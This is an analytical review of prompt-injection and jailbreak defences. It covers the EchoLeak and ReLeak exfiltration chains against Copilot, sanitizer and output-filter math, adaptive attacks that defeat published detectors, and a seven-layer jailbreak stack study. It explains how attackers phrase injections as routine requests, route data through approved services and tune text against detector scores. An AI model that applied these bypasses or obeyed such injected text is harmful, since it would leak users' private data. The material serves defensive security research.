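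Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the discoverers' account of the safeguards that failed.

| Safeguard | What it checked | What it was meant to stop | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | The incoming email | Instructions aimed at Copilot | The instructions looked like a request to the employee |
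| Link redaction | Copilot's answer | Links and images from outside the organisation | It recognised only some ways of writing a link |
| Content security policy, a list of sites the browser may load from | The address of the image | Requests to unapproved sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request |

Copilot also normally cites the emails it draws on, which might have alerted the employee, but the attacker's email contained an instruction not to cite it.

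Ravia thinks that such an email is inherently hard to detect, because business email is full of instructions to its recipient. The attacker's email never mentioned AI or Copilot, so a classifier that relied on trigger words would have had little to find. The link redaction failed because the program that displays Copilot's answers accepted more link formats than the redaction covered. *GitInject* (2026), which studies injection in the automated pipelines that build software, criticises a defence that lists every dangerous path as "chasing a specification it does not control". The same criticism applies to Microsoft's link redaction, which had to keep up with every format that the display program accepted.

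The researchers got past the browser restriction by searching its list of approved sites for one that would forward a request. The first site they found worked only if the employee accepted an invitation, but the second needed no action.

Two of the three failed safeguards, the redaction and the browser restriction, were therefore fixed rules. Microsoft prefers such rules for the guarantees they give, but these two failed because of ordinary gaps in the software, which AI's unpredictability does not explain. Adir Gruss, a cofounder of Aim Security, attributed the failure of Microsoft's defences to that unpredictability and to the many ways to attack AI (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

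### Exploitation and repair

Nobody has reported that criminals used EchoLeak. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as not exploited and fully mitigated. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public vulnerability record. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive there was no evidence of attacks on customers. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Microsoft runs the service and holds most of the logs.

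Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. According to Gruss, the company first tried a fix in April 2025 and found further problems in May. It then completed the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published the advisory on 11 June.

The advisory does not explain what Microsoft changed. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based largely on the discoverers' account, describes two changes. Copilot now strips that link format and embedded images from incoming outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. The first change closes one particular route. The second can keep the attacker's text from reaching the model, but it would be of little use to a recruiter who needs the assistant to read applicants' emails.

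### A shared weakness or a chain of separate ones

EchoLeak was mainly a chain of separate weaknesses, although a single email exploited them all. The safeguards checked different things, and each had its own gap. Even if Microsoft had trained the classifier to catch the email, the redaction would have missed the link format the email used. Ravia likewise describes the main attack as three distinct vulnerabilities.

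When invisible characters defeat several detectors, normalising the text can help them all. But if an attack chains a different bypass for each layer, every layer needs its own repair. Any one repair may stop the original attack, but the attacker can keep the other steps and look for a way to replace the broken one. Some repairs stop only part of the attack. Without the forwarding service, for example, the browser would no longer have sent the data automatically, but Copilot could still have shown a link for the employee to click.

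We can't estimate how often each layer misses an attack from one successful email, but EchoLeak shows how an attacker can get past several layers without being lucky against all of them at once. The researchers first got a clickable link into the answer, then an image, and then found a way around the browser restriction that blocked the image.

If three layers fail independently and each lets through one variation in 100, an attacker who varies everything at once and learns only whether the whole attack worked needs a million attempts on average. If the attacker can see which layer stopped each attempt, they can get past the layers one at a time, with about 100 attempts each, or 300 in all.

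The second attacker must be able to change the part of the attack that defeats one layer without affecting the parts that defeat the others. This was possible with EchoLeak because the wording of the request, the format of the link and the address in it could each be chosen separately. It may be harder against two detectors that check the same text, because a change that gets past one can trigger the other. Layers that check different things are less likely to share a gap, but they can be easier to defeat one at a time. Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot. An attacker could do similar work on a separate account, where the victim's logs would not record the failed attempts.

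Copilot needed all of these safeguards because its design let the model read outside email together with private documents. Gruss calls this mixture of trusted and untrusted data the basic design flaw. In a blog post, Willison groups EchoLeak with similar flaws in a dozen earlier products that combined private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out. This shared design does not explain why the redaction missed a link format, but removing any of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft even if the safeguards have gaps.

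Later attacks suggest that repairing individual steps was not enough. In December 2026 the same team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft's injection protections failed to prevent any of them. One attack sent data out through Bing, another through a service that processes documents in the background, and the third through the environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft patched one of the flaws in September and the other two in November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

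TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) quotes Cato's finding that Copilot refused a direct instruction but obeyed one presented as a routine business requirement. EchoLeak had also relied on an ordinary-looking request. All these attacks therefore exploited the same weakness on the input side. Better resistance to such requests would have helped against all of them, whereas blocking one output route left the others open.

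### Sanitizers and the detectors inside them

Microsoft's reported change to incoming content sanitizes it without a detector. The software deletes a type of formatting from every outside message, malicious or not. It can miss formats that nobody has listed, and it does not remove instructions written in plain prose.

A sanitizer that removes instructions has to find them first. It might compare each sentence with known attacks, score sentences with a classifier, or use a language model to mark any text that gives the assistant instructions. It then deletes or rewrites the text it finds and passes on the rest.

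Let d be the share of attacks that the sanitizer detects, and r the share of detected attacks that it makes harmless. The share that gets through is:

miss rate = (1 − d) + d(1 − r)

If d is 90% and r is 95%, 14.5% of attacks get through. Perfect removal would reduce this only to 10%, the detector's miss rate. If the stack already blocks emails with the same detector at the same setting, the sanitizer has nothing to remove, because it receives only emails in which the detector found nothing. It can still add protection if the developer makes its setting more sensitive, since deleting one harmless sentence does less damage than blocking a whole application.

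EchoLeak's wording would also be a problem for a sanitizer, because an email that asks an employee to compile project files may be an attack or a normal request from a client. A sanitizer that deleted every request would make Copilot useless for summarising email, and one that deleted only suspicious requests would have to tell attacks from normal requests, which Microsoft's classifier failed to do.

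Vauban's *Defense Complementarity*, the documentation of a software project, describes a sanitizer that repeatedly checks a prompt for adversarial content and rewrites it. If the prompt is still not clean after a set number of rounds, the sanitizer blocks it. Repeating the process helps when the first rewrite leaves part of an attack behind, but not when the check fails to detect the attack.

Vauban tested the sanitizer alongside activation steering, which monitors a model's internal activations for a pattern associated with refusing requests and adjusts them when the pattern is strong enough. The test used 34 attack configurations on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. The sanitizer blocked 8 of them (23.5%), steering blocked 24 (70.6%), and the two together blocked 30 (88.2%), so four got past both. If the two defences failed independently, between seven and eight would be expected to get past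 both.

Vauban reports a correlation of −0.52 between the two defences, and the counts give a φ of about −0.55. The result depends on six configurations that the sanitizer caught and steering missed. If the 34 attacks were unrelated, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about once in 300 tests. But the configurations were variants of the same type of attack, so they provide much less evidence than 34 unrelated attacks would.

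Vauban's explanation also contradicts itself. It attributes the result to steering missing adversarial text in the middle of a prompt and the sanitizer missing it at either end. But a table on the same page lists the middle as difficult for both defences, and the four configurations that beat both had their text there. The test is at most a reason to try the same pairing on a larger and more varied set of attacks.

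### Exact matching against an adaptive attacker

The simplest kind of output filter looks for known strings, such as a password. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of filter with other defences and concluded that only the filter withstood the attacks. Most of these researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

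The researchers put three secrets in the system prompt of an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters turned off. A second copy of Gemini attacked it with ten direct injections per round. After each round, the attacker kept the five most successful injections, rewrote them, and added attempts based on the assistant's earlier replies or on the strategies the attacker had used least. A reply scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the assistant's name and 0.05 for each run of at least seven words copied from the prompt. A test ended at a score of 0.9 or after 500 rounds, though the researchers stopped testing the undefended assistant once it had revealed its whole prompt.

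| Defence | Round at which the score reached 0.9 |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Pattern rules and an LLM judge on the input | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| User's text marked as data | 84 |
| System prompt given priority over the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| All of these defences together | Not reached (highest score 0.10) |
| Output filter alone | Not reached (highest score 0) |
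| All of these defences and the output filter | Not reached (highest score 0) |

Deep and colleagues call the defence in the second row input sanitization, but it blocks prompts rather than editing them. It combines two different mechanisms, but the attacker found a prompt that got past both and extracted the secrets. The judge also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the judge and the protected model may have failed together, although the paper does not analyse the overlap.

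To confirm the output filter's result, the researchers ran the filter alone and the full stack three times each, for 500 rounds per run. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000. More importantly, the score counts only text copied from the system prompt, and the filter blocks any reply that contains such text. A reply that encodes a secret or spells it out one character at a time can therefore get past the filter without being counted as a leak.

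Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both the filter and the score miss encoded and reworded leaks. The attacker used the same score to choose which attacks to develop. Every attack on the filter scored zero, so the attacker had no successes to build on and no reward for an encoded leak. It could still learn from the wording of the replies, but it could adapt much less than it had against the other defences.

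The paper argues that output filtering works because the secrets form a finite set, whereas attackers can phrase their requests in endless ways. But each secret can also be expressed in endless ways. *SoK* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, reports that in a 2024 contest where teams attacked chatbots guarding a secret, the winning strategies included rewording the secret and using the filters to check guesses. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that a string filter stops exact copies of the strings it covers. This guarantee is useful for a password, though Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping passwords out of prompts so that the model cannot reveal them.

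The paper gives no false-refusal rate for the filter. A filter that matches any phrase from a system prompt could block harmless answers, because instructions often contain common phrases.

The stack without the output filter did better than the paper's conclusion suggests. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10. One secret would have scored 0.30, so no exact copy of a secret got out, even though the attacker had extracted secrets from each of the stack's defences when it was used alone. This result supports stacking, but it comes from a single run and doesn't rule out the possibility that the defences shared nearly all their weaknesses. The best individual defence broke after about 2,770 attacks. If the whole stack had been no better than that defence and had failed at the same steady rate, 5,000 attacks would have produced about 1.8 breakthroughs on average,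 with a 16% chance of none.

### Judging the content or limiting the destination

Deep and colleagues suggest adding a language model that checks replies for reworded secrets. Because it would check meaning, it could catch a leak that shares no string with the original. They add that this filter must be outside the user's influence, which is difficult to achieve completely because the filter has to read the reply, and an attacker who controls the assistant can influence its contents. The text that HiddenLayer's researchers wrote for OpenAI's judge is an example of what an attacker might try to include.

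Vauban's stack also has an output monitor, which checks finished replies and can make the model try again. Vauban reports that the monitor raised the share of blocked attacks to roughly 100%, but only four configurations had got past the other two defences.

Copilot's answer became harmful only because part of it went to an outsider, so the useful check against EchoLeak is on where the data goes. Exact matching would have worked poorly because nobody can list every sensitive sentence in a company's email in advance. Judging the content would also have worked poorly, because the employee was entitled to read all the information in the answer.

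Such a limit is more reliable when ordinary code enforces it, because an injected instruction cannot make the code allow an exception. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) tested a rule in the model's instructions that listed permitted addresses and told the model to refuse requests for any others. Prompt-level rules like this one held in all four direct attack scenarios on every model tested, but gave inconsistent results against an indirect attack.

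EchoLeak shows that enforcement in code is not sufficient either. The browser correctly allowed a request to an approved Microsoft service, and that service then contacted the attacker's server. In SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw that Microsoft fixed before anyone exploited it, the data left through Bing. The Next Web notes that a policy that allows requests to Bing would not block this route. Browser policies also do not apply to Microsoft's own services, as TechRadar points out in its account of ReLeak.

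A destination limit therefore has to cover the final destination and every component that can make requests on the assistant's behalf. If a service fetches addresses supplied by others, developers should also leave it off the approved list or prevent it from contacting unapproved sites. These are ordinary network security measures, and engineers can check them without predicting how an attacker will word an email.

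Asking the user for approval can limit the damage too. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. This would not have stopped EchoLeak, because loading an image did not need approval.

Microsoft is also researching FIDES, a more general approach that uses information-flow control, which labels data by its origin or sensitivity and tracks the labels as the data moves. A rule could then forbid any outside request once the model has read both a stranger's email and a confidential file, whatever format the link takes. But the rule would also block some legitimate work, such as a reply to an applicant that draws on an internal salary document.

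## Published detectors against attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks written in advance, usually with other defences in mind. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, still works this way. It draws its attacks from six fixed types and gives the attacker no feedback from the detector. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester designs attacks against the defence being tested, sees how it responds and tries again. This is closer to what a determined candidate would do to the recruiter's assistant.

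### One text, two conditions

An adaptive tester searches for a text that meets two conditions at once: the detector labels it benign, and the assistant carries out the attacker's instruction. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, combine the two in one quantity, which the search tries to make as small as possible:

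L = α · L_attack + (1 − α) · L_detect

L_attack is large when the model is unlikely to take the attacker's action, and L_detect is large when the detector is likely to flag the text. The weight α sets how much each term counts, and Zhan and colleagues weighted them equally. Hackett and colleagues' evasion rates measured only whether text got past the detector, although evading the detector can make it harder to get the model to take the attacker's action.

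The success rate in an adaptive evaluation also counts something different from a miss rate. It is usually the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one working text before it ran out of attempts. If each attempt works with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that stops 98% of individual attempts can therefore lose in most scenarios. An adaptive success rate of 90% does not mean that the detector misses 90% of attacks, so it is the wrong number to use in the joint-miss formula.

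### How often the search succeeded

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, ten against injection and two against jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It used four classes of attack and chose whichever seemed most promising for each defence:

- Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal calculations to decide which tokens to change.
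- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for success.
- Search attacks have a language model rewrite the better earlier attempts.
- Human attackers write and revise their own texts.

Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model to resist, two run a hidden test of whether a text diverts a model, and four are detectors. The attacks beat nearly all of the eight that are not detectors almost every time. They beat Spotlighting in 99% of scenarios with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although a standard fixed attack had succeeded in only 28%. With Llama 3.3 70B as the protected model, they beat MELON, one of the hidden tests, in 76% of scenarios when the attacker knew nothing about it and in 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

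Nasr and colleagues ran a search attack against the detectors on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 queries per scenario. After each attempt, the attacker received the detector's verdict and confidence score. Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are fine-tuned BERT-type classifiers, and Model Armor is a proprietary Google service.

| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
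|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |

The medians are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and exclude scenarios where the search never succeeded. Utility measures how well the assistant still does its users' tasks. The Protect AI rates exclude some attack goals that became impossible because the detector mistook the secret itself for an attack, so the 81% rate with GPT-5 Mini does not mean that the detector made the assistant less safe.

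PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it reduced the assistant's utility by almost half. Frequent blocking cannot fully explain its resistance, because Protect AI reduced utility just as much and the attacker still succeeded in 90% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep even this much resistance at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Prompt Guard had little effect on utility but also gave little protection. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with or without it.

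As a group, people did better than the search. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that people and the search both attacked, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The people had an advantage, because many of them worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three participants who each tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Participants produced hundreds of successful injections against the detectors, including 123 in the strictest setting.

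The competition's percentages are harder to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against the undefended agent and 23.8% succeeded when Prompt Guard 2 protected it. A filter that removes suspicious text would hardly help an attacker, so the rise more likely reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted shorter versions of a winning text, since the shortest one earned a prize.

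Zhan and colleagues had reached a similar result seven months earlier, with weaker models and an attacker who had more access. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the agent and of eight defences, and tested agents built on Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B on 100 injections. More than half of the adapted injections succeeded against every defence they attacked. A Protect AI detector had caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of those adapted for the Vicuna agent and 10% for the Llama agent.

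The LLM judge ran on the same model as the agent. The Llama judge caught 72% of the original injections, more than the Protect AI detector, so sharing a model did not stop it from recognising ordinary attacks. The attacks were less effective in longer documents. In a small test on AgentDojo, adapted text got past the judge and succeeded against the Llama agent in 5 of 16 cases, compared with 9 of 16 when the agent had no defence.

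### How a good average score can hide a high miss rate

Even without an adaptive attacker, a detector's headline score can be misleading. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested two detectors, Attention Tracker and the first version of Prompt Guard. Attention Tracker flags a text if it draws a language model's internal attention away from the developer's instruction. The table gives results for a standard handwritten attack on two benchmarks.

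| Detector | Benchmark | AUC | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | OpenPromptInjection | 0.92 | 89% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard | MMLU-PI | 0.75 | 84% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | OpenPromptInjection | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Attention Tracker | MMLU-PI | 1.00 | 0% | 69% |

AUC depends only on how a detector ranks texts, so it averages over every threshold the developer might choose, whereas a deployed detector uses one. Suppose harmless texts score between 0.1 and 0.2 and attacks are spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9. Every attack ranks above every harmless text, so the AUC is 1, but if the developer sets the threshold at 0.7, the detector misses two thirds of the attacks. Attention Tracker had this problem on MMLU-PI, which Jia and colleagues built from multiple-choice questions. Prompt Guard had the opposite problem, because nearly everything scored above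 its threshold and so it flagged harmless texts too.

A lower threshold would have fixed Attention Tracker's performance on that benchmark, but a developer has to set the threshold before knowing what attacks will arrive. An adaptive attacker also changes the detector's scores. When Jia and colleagues optimised only the text that introduces the injected instruction, Attention Tracker missed 66% of attacks on OpenPromptInjection and all of them on MMLU-PI. When they optimised the instruction as well, the miss rate on OpenPromptInjection rose to 96%. They used only 50 and 25 test cases, and did not run an adaptive attack on Prompt Guard.

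Every text that evaded Attention Tracker also made the model give the attacker's answer. In this case, evading the detector did not conflict with attacking the model, even though the detector monitored that same model.

### Whether one text beats several defences

These evaluations show that an attacker can beat each defence, but they provide much less evidence that one text can beat several. Each successful text in the search attacks did get past two layers, the detector and the model's own resistance. Nasr and colleagues also write that their attacks work when developers combine several guardrails, but they describe testing each defence in isolation and report no success rate for two detectors together.

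Their results do set a minimum for how often all three detectors fail on the same goals. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search beat Prompt Guard in 94% of scenarios, Model Armor in 90% and PIGuard in 71%, so it must have beaten all three in at least 55%. It could have used a different text against each detector, so this figure measures overlap between separate attacks, which Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish from failure on a shared prompt.

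The successful texts that Nasr and colleagues print resemble each other: against several detectors, the text presents the attacker's action as a routine step that the assistant must complete before it can do the user's task. Such a text looks like ordinary business, as EchoLeak's email did, so several detectors could plausibly miss the same one. Giving each text to all four detectors would be an easy way to check, but the paper reports no such test.

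The closest thing to a test of stacking defences compares Llama 3.3 70B with MetaSecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training to resist injections. Running MetaSecAlign behind a detector therefore combines two defences.

| Detector | Success, Llama | Success, MetaSecAlign | Median queries, Llama | Median queries, MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 |
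| Prompt Guard | 99% | 95% | 22 | 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |

The training cut the fixed attack's success rate against the model alone from 35% to 5%. Against the search, it made the attacker use two to three times as many queries but barely changed how often the attack succeeded.

Zhan and colleagues reused attacks across defences. Text optimised against one defence usually worked best against that defence, and the gap was large for the strongest defences. They also took text optimised against an undefended Vicuna agent and tried it on a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model finds improbable, and on a sanitizer that paraphrases incoming text. The attacks partly transferred, succeeding in 24% of cases against the filter and 53% against the paraphraser, compared with 76% and 79% for text optimised against each. Zhan and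 colleagues did not attack any combination of defences, but they suggest that using their three detectors together might catch more injections.

Research on images had already shown that incomplete transfer is less reassuring than it seems. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) combined three detectors of altered images that were not designed to work together. One examined the image, another the inner layers of the image classifier, and the third estimated how typical the classifier's final internal representation was. They first made altered images to defeat each detector separately and tested them on the other two.

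| Images made to defeat | Also fooled image detector | Also fooled inner-layer detector | Also fooled typicality detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer detector | 51% | – | 92% |
| Typicality detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Images made to fool either of the first two detectors nearly always fooled the third, the typicality detector, but images made for the typicality detector seldom fooled the other two. A tester who started with the typicality detector would have concluded that the three were quite diverse.

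He and colleagues then attacked all three together by treating them as a single detector whose score is the highest of the three. The average change needed to fool the classifier rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three, and people still could not see it. An attacker who optimises against the whole stack does not have to rely on transfer. Images are an easier target than emails, though, because an attacker can change every pixel slightly. The result is a reason to distrust combinations of weak detectors, but it is only weak evidence of how many combinations of text detectors would fail.

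### Access, feedback and the number of attempts

Giving the attacker scores and 800 queries overstates the access many real attackers have. A candidate who emails a recruiter, for example, does not normally see a detector's confidence score and may get no reply at all. Researchers disagree about how much access to allow. *BASIS* (2026), which tests a detector built on a model's attention, treats an attacker who can see the detector's scores as stronger than the standard one. *AttriGuard* (2026), which tests a defence for agents, gives the attacker a description of the defence, 200 attempts per case and feedback on behaviour, such as which tool calls the defence blocked.

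The best evidence for this objection comes from *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest in which people wrote 208,000 injections. To succeed, an injection had to be among the messages the assistant retrieved, evade the defences and produce a tool call with the right details. Fewer than 1% succeeded. Combining all the defences worked best. Together they caught 99.8% of attacks in a later analysis, and nobody beat the combination protecting GPT-4o mini in the second phase. But these rates average over all submissions, including weak ones, and an attacker needs only one that works. If the combined defences missed 0.2% of all 208,000 submissions, about 400 would get past them.

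An attacker's limited access also protects a deployer less than it appears to. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked are free to download, so an attacker can test emails on a private copy, see the scores, and send only the final version. With an account on the same assistant, the attacker can test emails against the model too. The attacker still has to guess which detector the recruiter's company uses and how it is set up. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) assumes the attacker knows everything except secret credentials. The human competitors did not know whether a defence was in place. When the search succeeded, it typically needed a few dozen of its 800 available queries.

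These findings show that a good result on a fixed test does not prove a defence is secure. The 90% figure does not predict how many real malicious emails will succeed, and Nasr and colleagues say that they were not studying how hard each defence is to break.

The number of attempts also changes how much shared misses matter. In the table below, each layer misses 2% of attempts, and the last two columns use the formula for repeated attempts.

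| Stack | One attempt | 100 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| Two layers, φ = 0.4 | 0.82% | 56% | 99.9% |
| Two layers, independent misses | 0.04% | 4% | 27% |

Both stacks look safe against a single attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker has a better than even chance of getting past the layers with correlated misses and a 4% chance of getting past the independent ones. These figures assume that the attacker learns nothing between attempts, so someone who revises each text after seeing the result should do better. Limiting attempts and feedback is therefore worthwhile even if the detectors stay the same, provided the attacker cannot practise elsewhere.

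Attackers with a fixed budget may also succeed more often as attacking models improve. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents that share notes and their best attempts. They report that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a human competition worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, yet the swarm found injections that worked on the most robust models in their own tests. All the models they tested were less robust against more capable attackers. They switched off Gemini's external defences, so their results measure the models' own resistance and don't show how much a detector would have added.

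## A seven-layer stack measured pair by pair

In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same prompts to each layer of a seven-layer stack. They also attacked the layers one at a time and all together. They published a revised version with new figures in November.

Their attacks were jailbreaks, and they state that the study does not establish the same pattern for injection. But a tester could use the same design for injection by replacing the harmful requests with 100 actions an attacker might want the recruiter's assistant to take. The tester would face the same problems in interpreting the results. Determining whether each attack succeeded would be easier, because the assistant's logs record whether it sent an invitation, whereas somebody has to judge whether text is harmful.

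### The layers, the attack and what counts as a breach

The stack protected Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023 with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the tests on Llama-2-7B-chat, also from 2023, which refuses harmful requests far more readily. The table describes the layers and gives the Vicuna results.

| Layer | What it does | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts that contain a stretch of improbable text | 72% |
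| Token-anomaly check | Blocks prompts with unusual tokens | 74% |
| Middle probe | Classifies the prompt from activations in the middle of the protected model | 73% |
| Early probe | Does the same from activations nearer the input | 75% |
| Guard model | Uses a separate language model, Llama Guard 3 8B, to check the prompt and the response | 3% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text that should make the model readier to refuse | 75% |
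| Perturbation aggregator | Gets responses to several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 65% |

Each of the first four layers blocks a prompt when the prompt's score passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that the layer would block about 1% of ordinary instructions.

The attacks used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. For each request, a genetic search combined sentences from a fixed pool into fluent prompts, kept the ones most likely to make the model begin its answer by agreeing, and recombined them. It typically evaluated 720 candidates per request. Each search against a layer started from the final prompts of the search against the unprotected model, so attacks on layers involved more searching in total. The researchers ran every search three times with different random choices, so each percentage in the table covers 300 attempts.

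A breach means the search ended with a prompt that got past the layer and drew a response that an automated grader scored as harmful. The breach rate therefore differs from a filter's miss rate: a filter that never blocks anything has a breach rate of only about 74% here, because the model itself fails to produce harmful content in the remaining cases.

Only the guard model made a large difference, and the aggregator made a small one. The other five layers left the breach rate within the margin of error for the rate with no layer (69% to 79%). Some of them do work against other attacks. When Alotaibi and Ahmed appended one string of improbable text to every request, the likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts, but it blocked none of 100 fluent ones.

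### Comparing the layers with two runs against no layer

When the search attacked each layer separately, the same requests tended to succeed. Among the fifteen pairs of layers without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Taken alone, these values would suggest that the layers' weaknesses overlap strongly.

A comparison without any layers changes this reading. The researchers attacked the unprotected model three times and calculated φ between each pair of runs in the same way. The values were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. At a success rate of 74%, that means a second run succeeds on about 90% of the requests that the first run succeeded on, and on about 28% of the rest. This agreement can only come from the requests, the model, the search and the grader, because these runs had no defences that could share a weakness.

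Five of the fifteen pairs were above this baseline and ten were below. The two probes had the largest excess, 0.026, which is small compared with the spread of 0.094 between the three baseline values. The typical 95% interval for a single pair was 0.343 wide. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore could not distinguish any pair from the attack succeeding on the same requests twice. They claim that the experiment gives no reason to blame the combination of mechanisms, but not that the layers are independent, because a φ of 0.6 is far from zero.

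The breach rates make this result less surprising, because comparing two layers that hardly affect the attack is almost the same as comparing two runs against the unprotected model. The finding does not show whether two layers that each stopped many attacks would share weaknesses beyond the baseline.

Such a baseline is meaningful only if the searches are independent. A genetic search makes thousands of random choices, all generated from a starting number called a seed. If two layers reject nothing and do not change the search's goal, and both searches use the same seed, the second search repeats the first, and any differences between their results come from the grader. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that an earlier version of their work had this defect. In the revised study, no two searches share a seed, and any two have at most 2% of their final prompts in common. The newer figures should also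 replace the φ values of 0.30 to 0.75 that an earlier version gave for the fifteen pairs, based on a single run.

The six pairs that include the guard model had much lower φ values, from 0.014 to 0.110, but this is not evidence that the guard complements the other layers. When two layers have breach rates as far apart as 3% and 72%, φ cannot exceed about 0.11. The pair of the guard and the likelihood filter reached that limit, which means that nearly every request that breached the guard also breached the filter.

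### How much of the overlap comes from difficulty

Eckhardt and Lee had shown that uneven difficulty alone makes separate components fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed could estimate its effect, because their runs against the unprotected model show how easily each request succeeds when nothing is in the way. They used this as a measure of difficulty and calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of a correlation that a third quantity accounts for. The usual formula is:

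partial φ = (φ₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

Here φ₁₂ is the correlation between the two layers' breaches, and r₁ and r₂ are each layer's correlation with the difficulty measure. If φ₁₂ is 0.585 and r₁ and r₂ are both 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.19. On Vicuna, controlling for difficulty reduced the average correlation over the fifteen pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171.

They also fitted a model to all the attempts at once:

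log-odds of a breach = strength of the layer + ease of the request

The ease of a request varied with a standard deviation of 2.73, so a request one standard deviation easier than average had about 15 times the odds of a breach. If the layers shared nothing except the requests, this model predicts an average φ of 0.487, which is 83% of the observed value. The two methods measure slightly different things, so their percentages differ, but both leave little for a shared mechanism to explain.

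On Llama-2, where the attack succeeded on about 15 of the 100 requests, adjusting for difficulty removed only 34% of the association, lowering the average from 0.285 to 0.187. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to the setting, because when a search can break almost any request, the identity of the request accounts for most of the variation in the results. On Llama-2, chance in the search mattered more, and agreement between two runs against the unprotected model averaged only 0.304. The 34% may also understate the role of difficulty, because if chance decides which requests succeed, three runs give a poor measure of each request's difficulty, and adjusting for a poor measure removes too little of the association.

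The baseline on Llama-2 was also too unstable to test the pairs against, with values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, the researchers had only the first value. No pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. That conclusion no longer held after the third run produced the other two values.

### Sending the same prompts to every layer

For the test on shared prompts, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from all eight searches, seven against layers and one against the unprotected Vicuna. They sent the resulting 800 prompts to every layer and to the model with no layer.

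| Layer | Prompts blocked | φ with the results for no layer | Breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Early probe | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly check | 7 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Middle probe | 30 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
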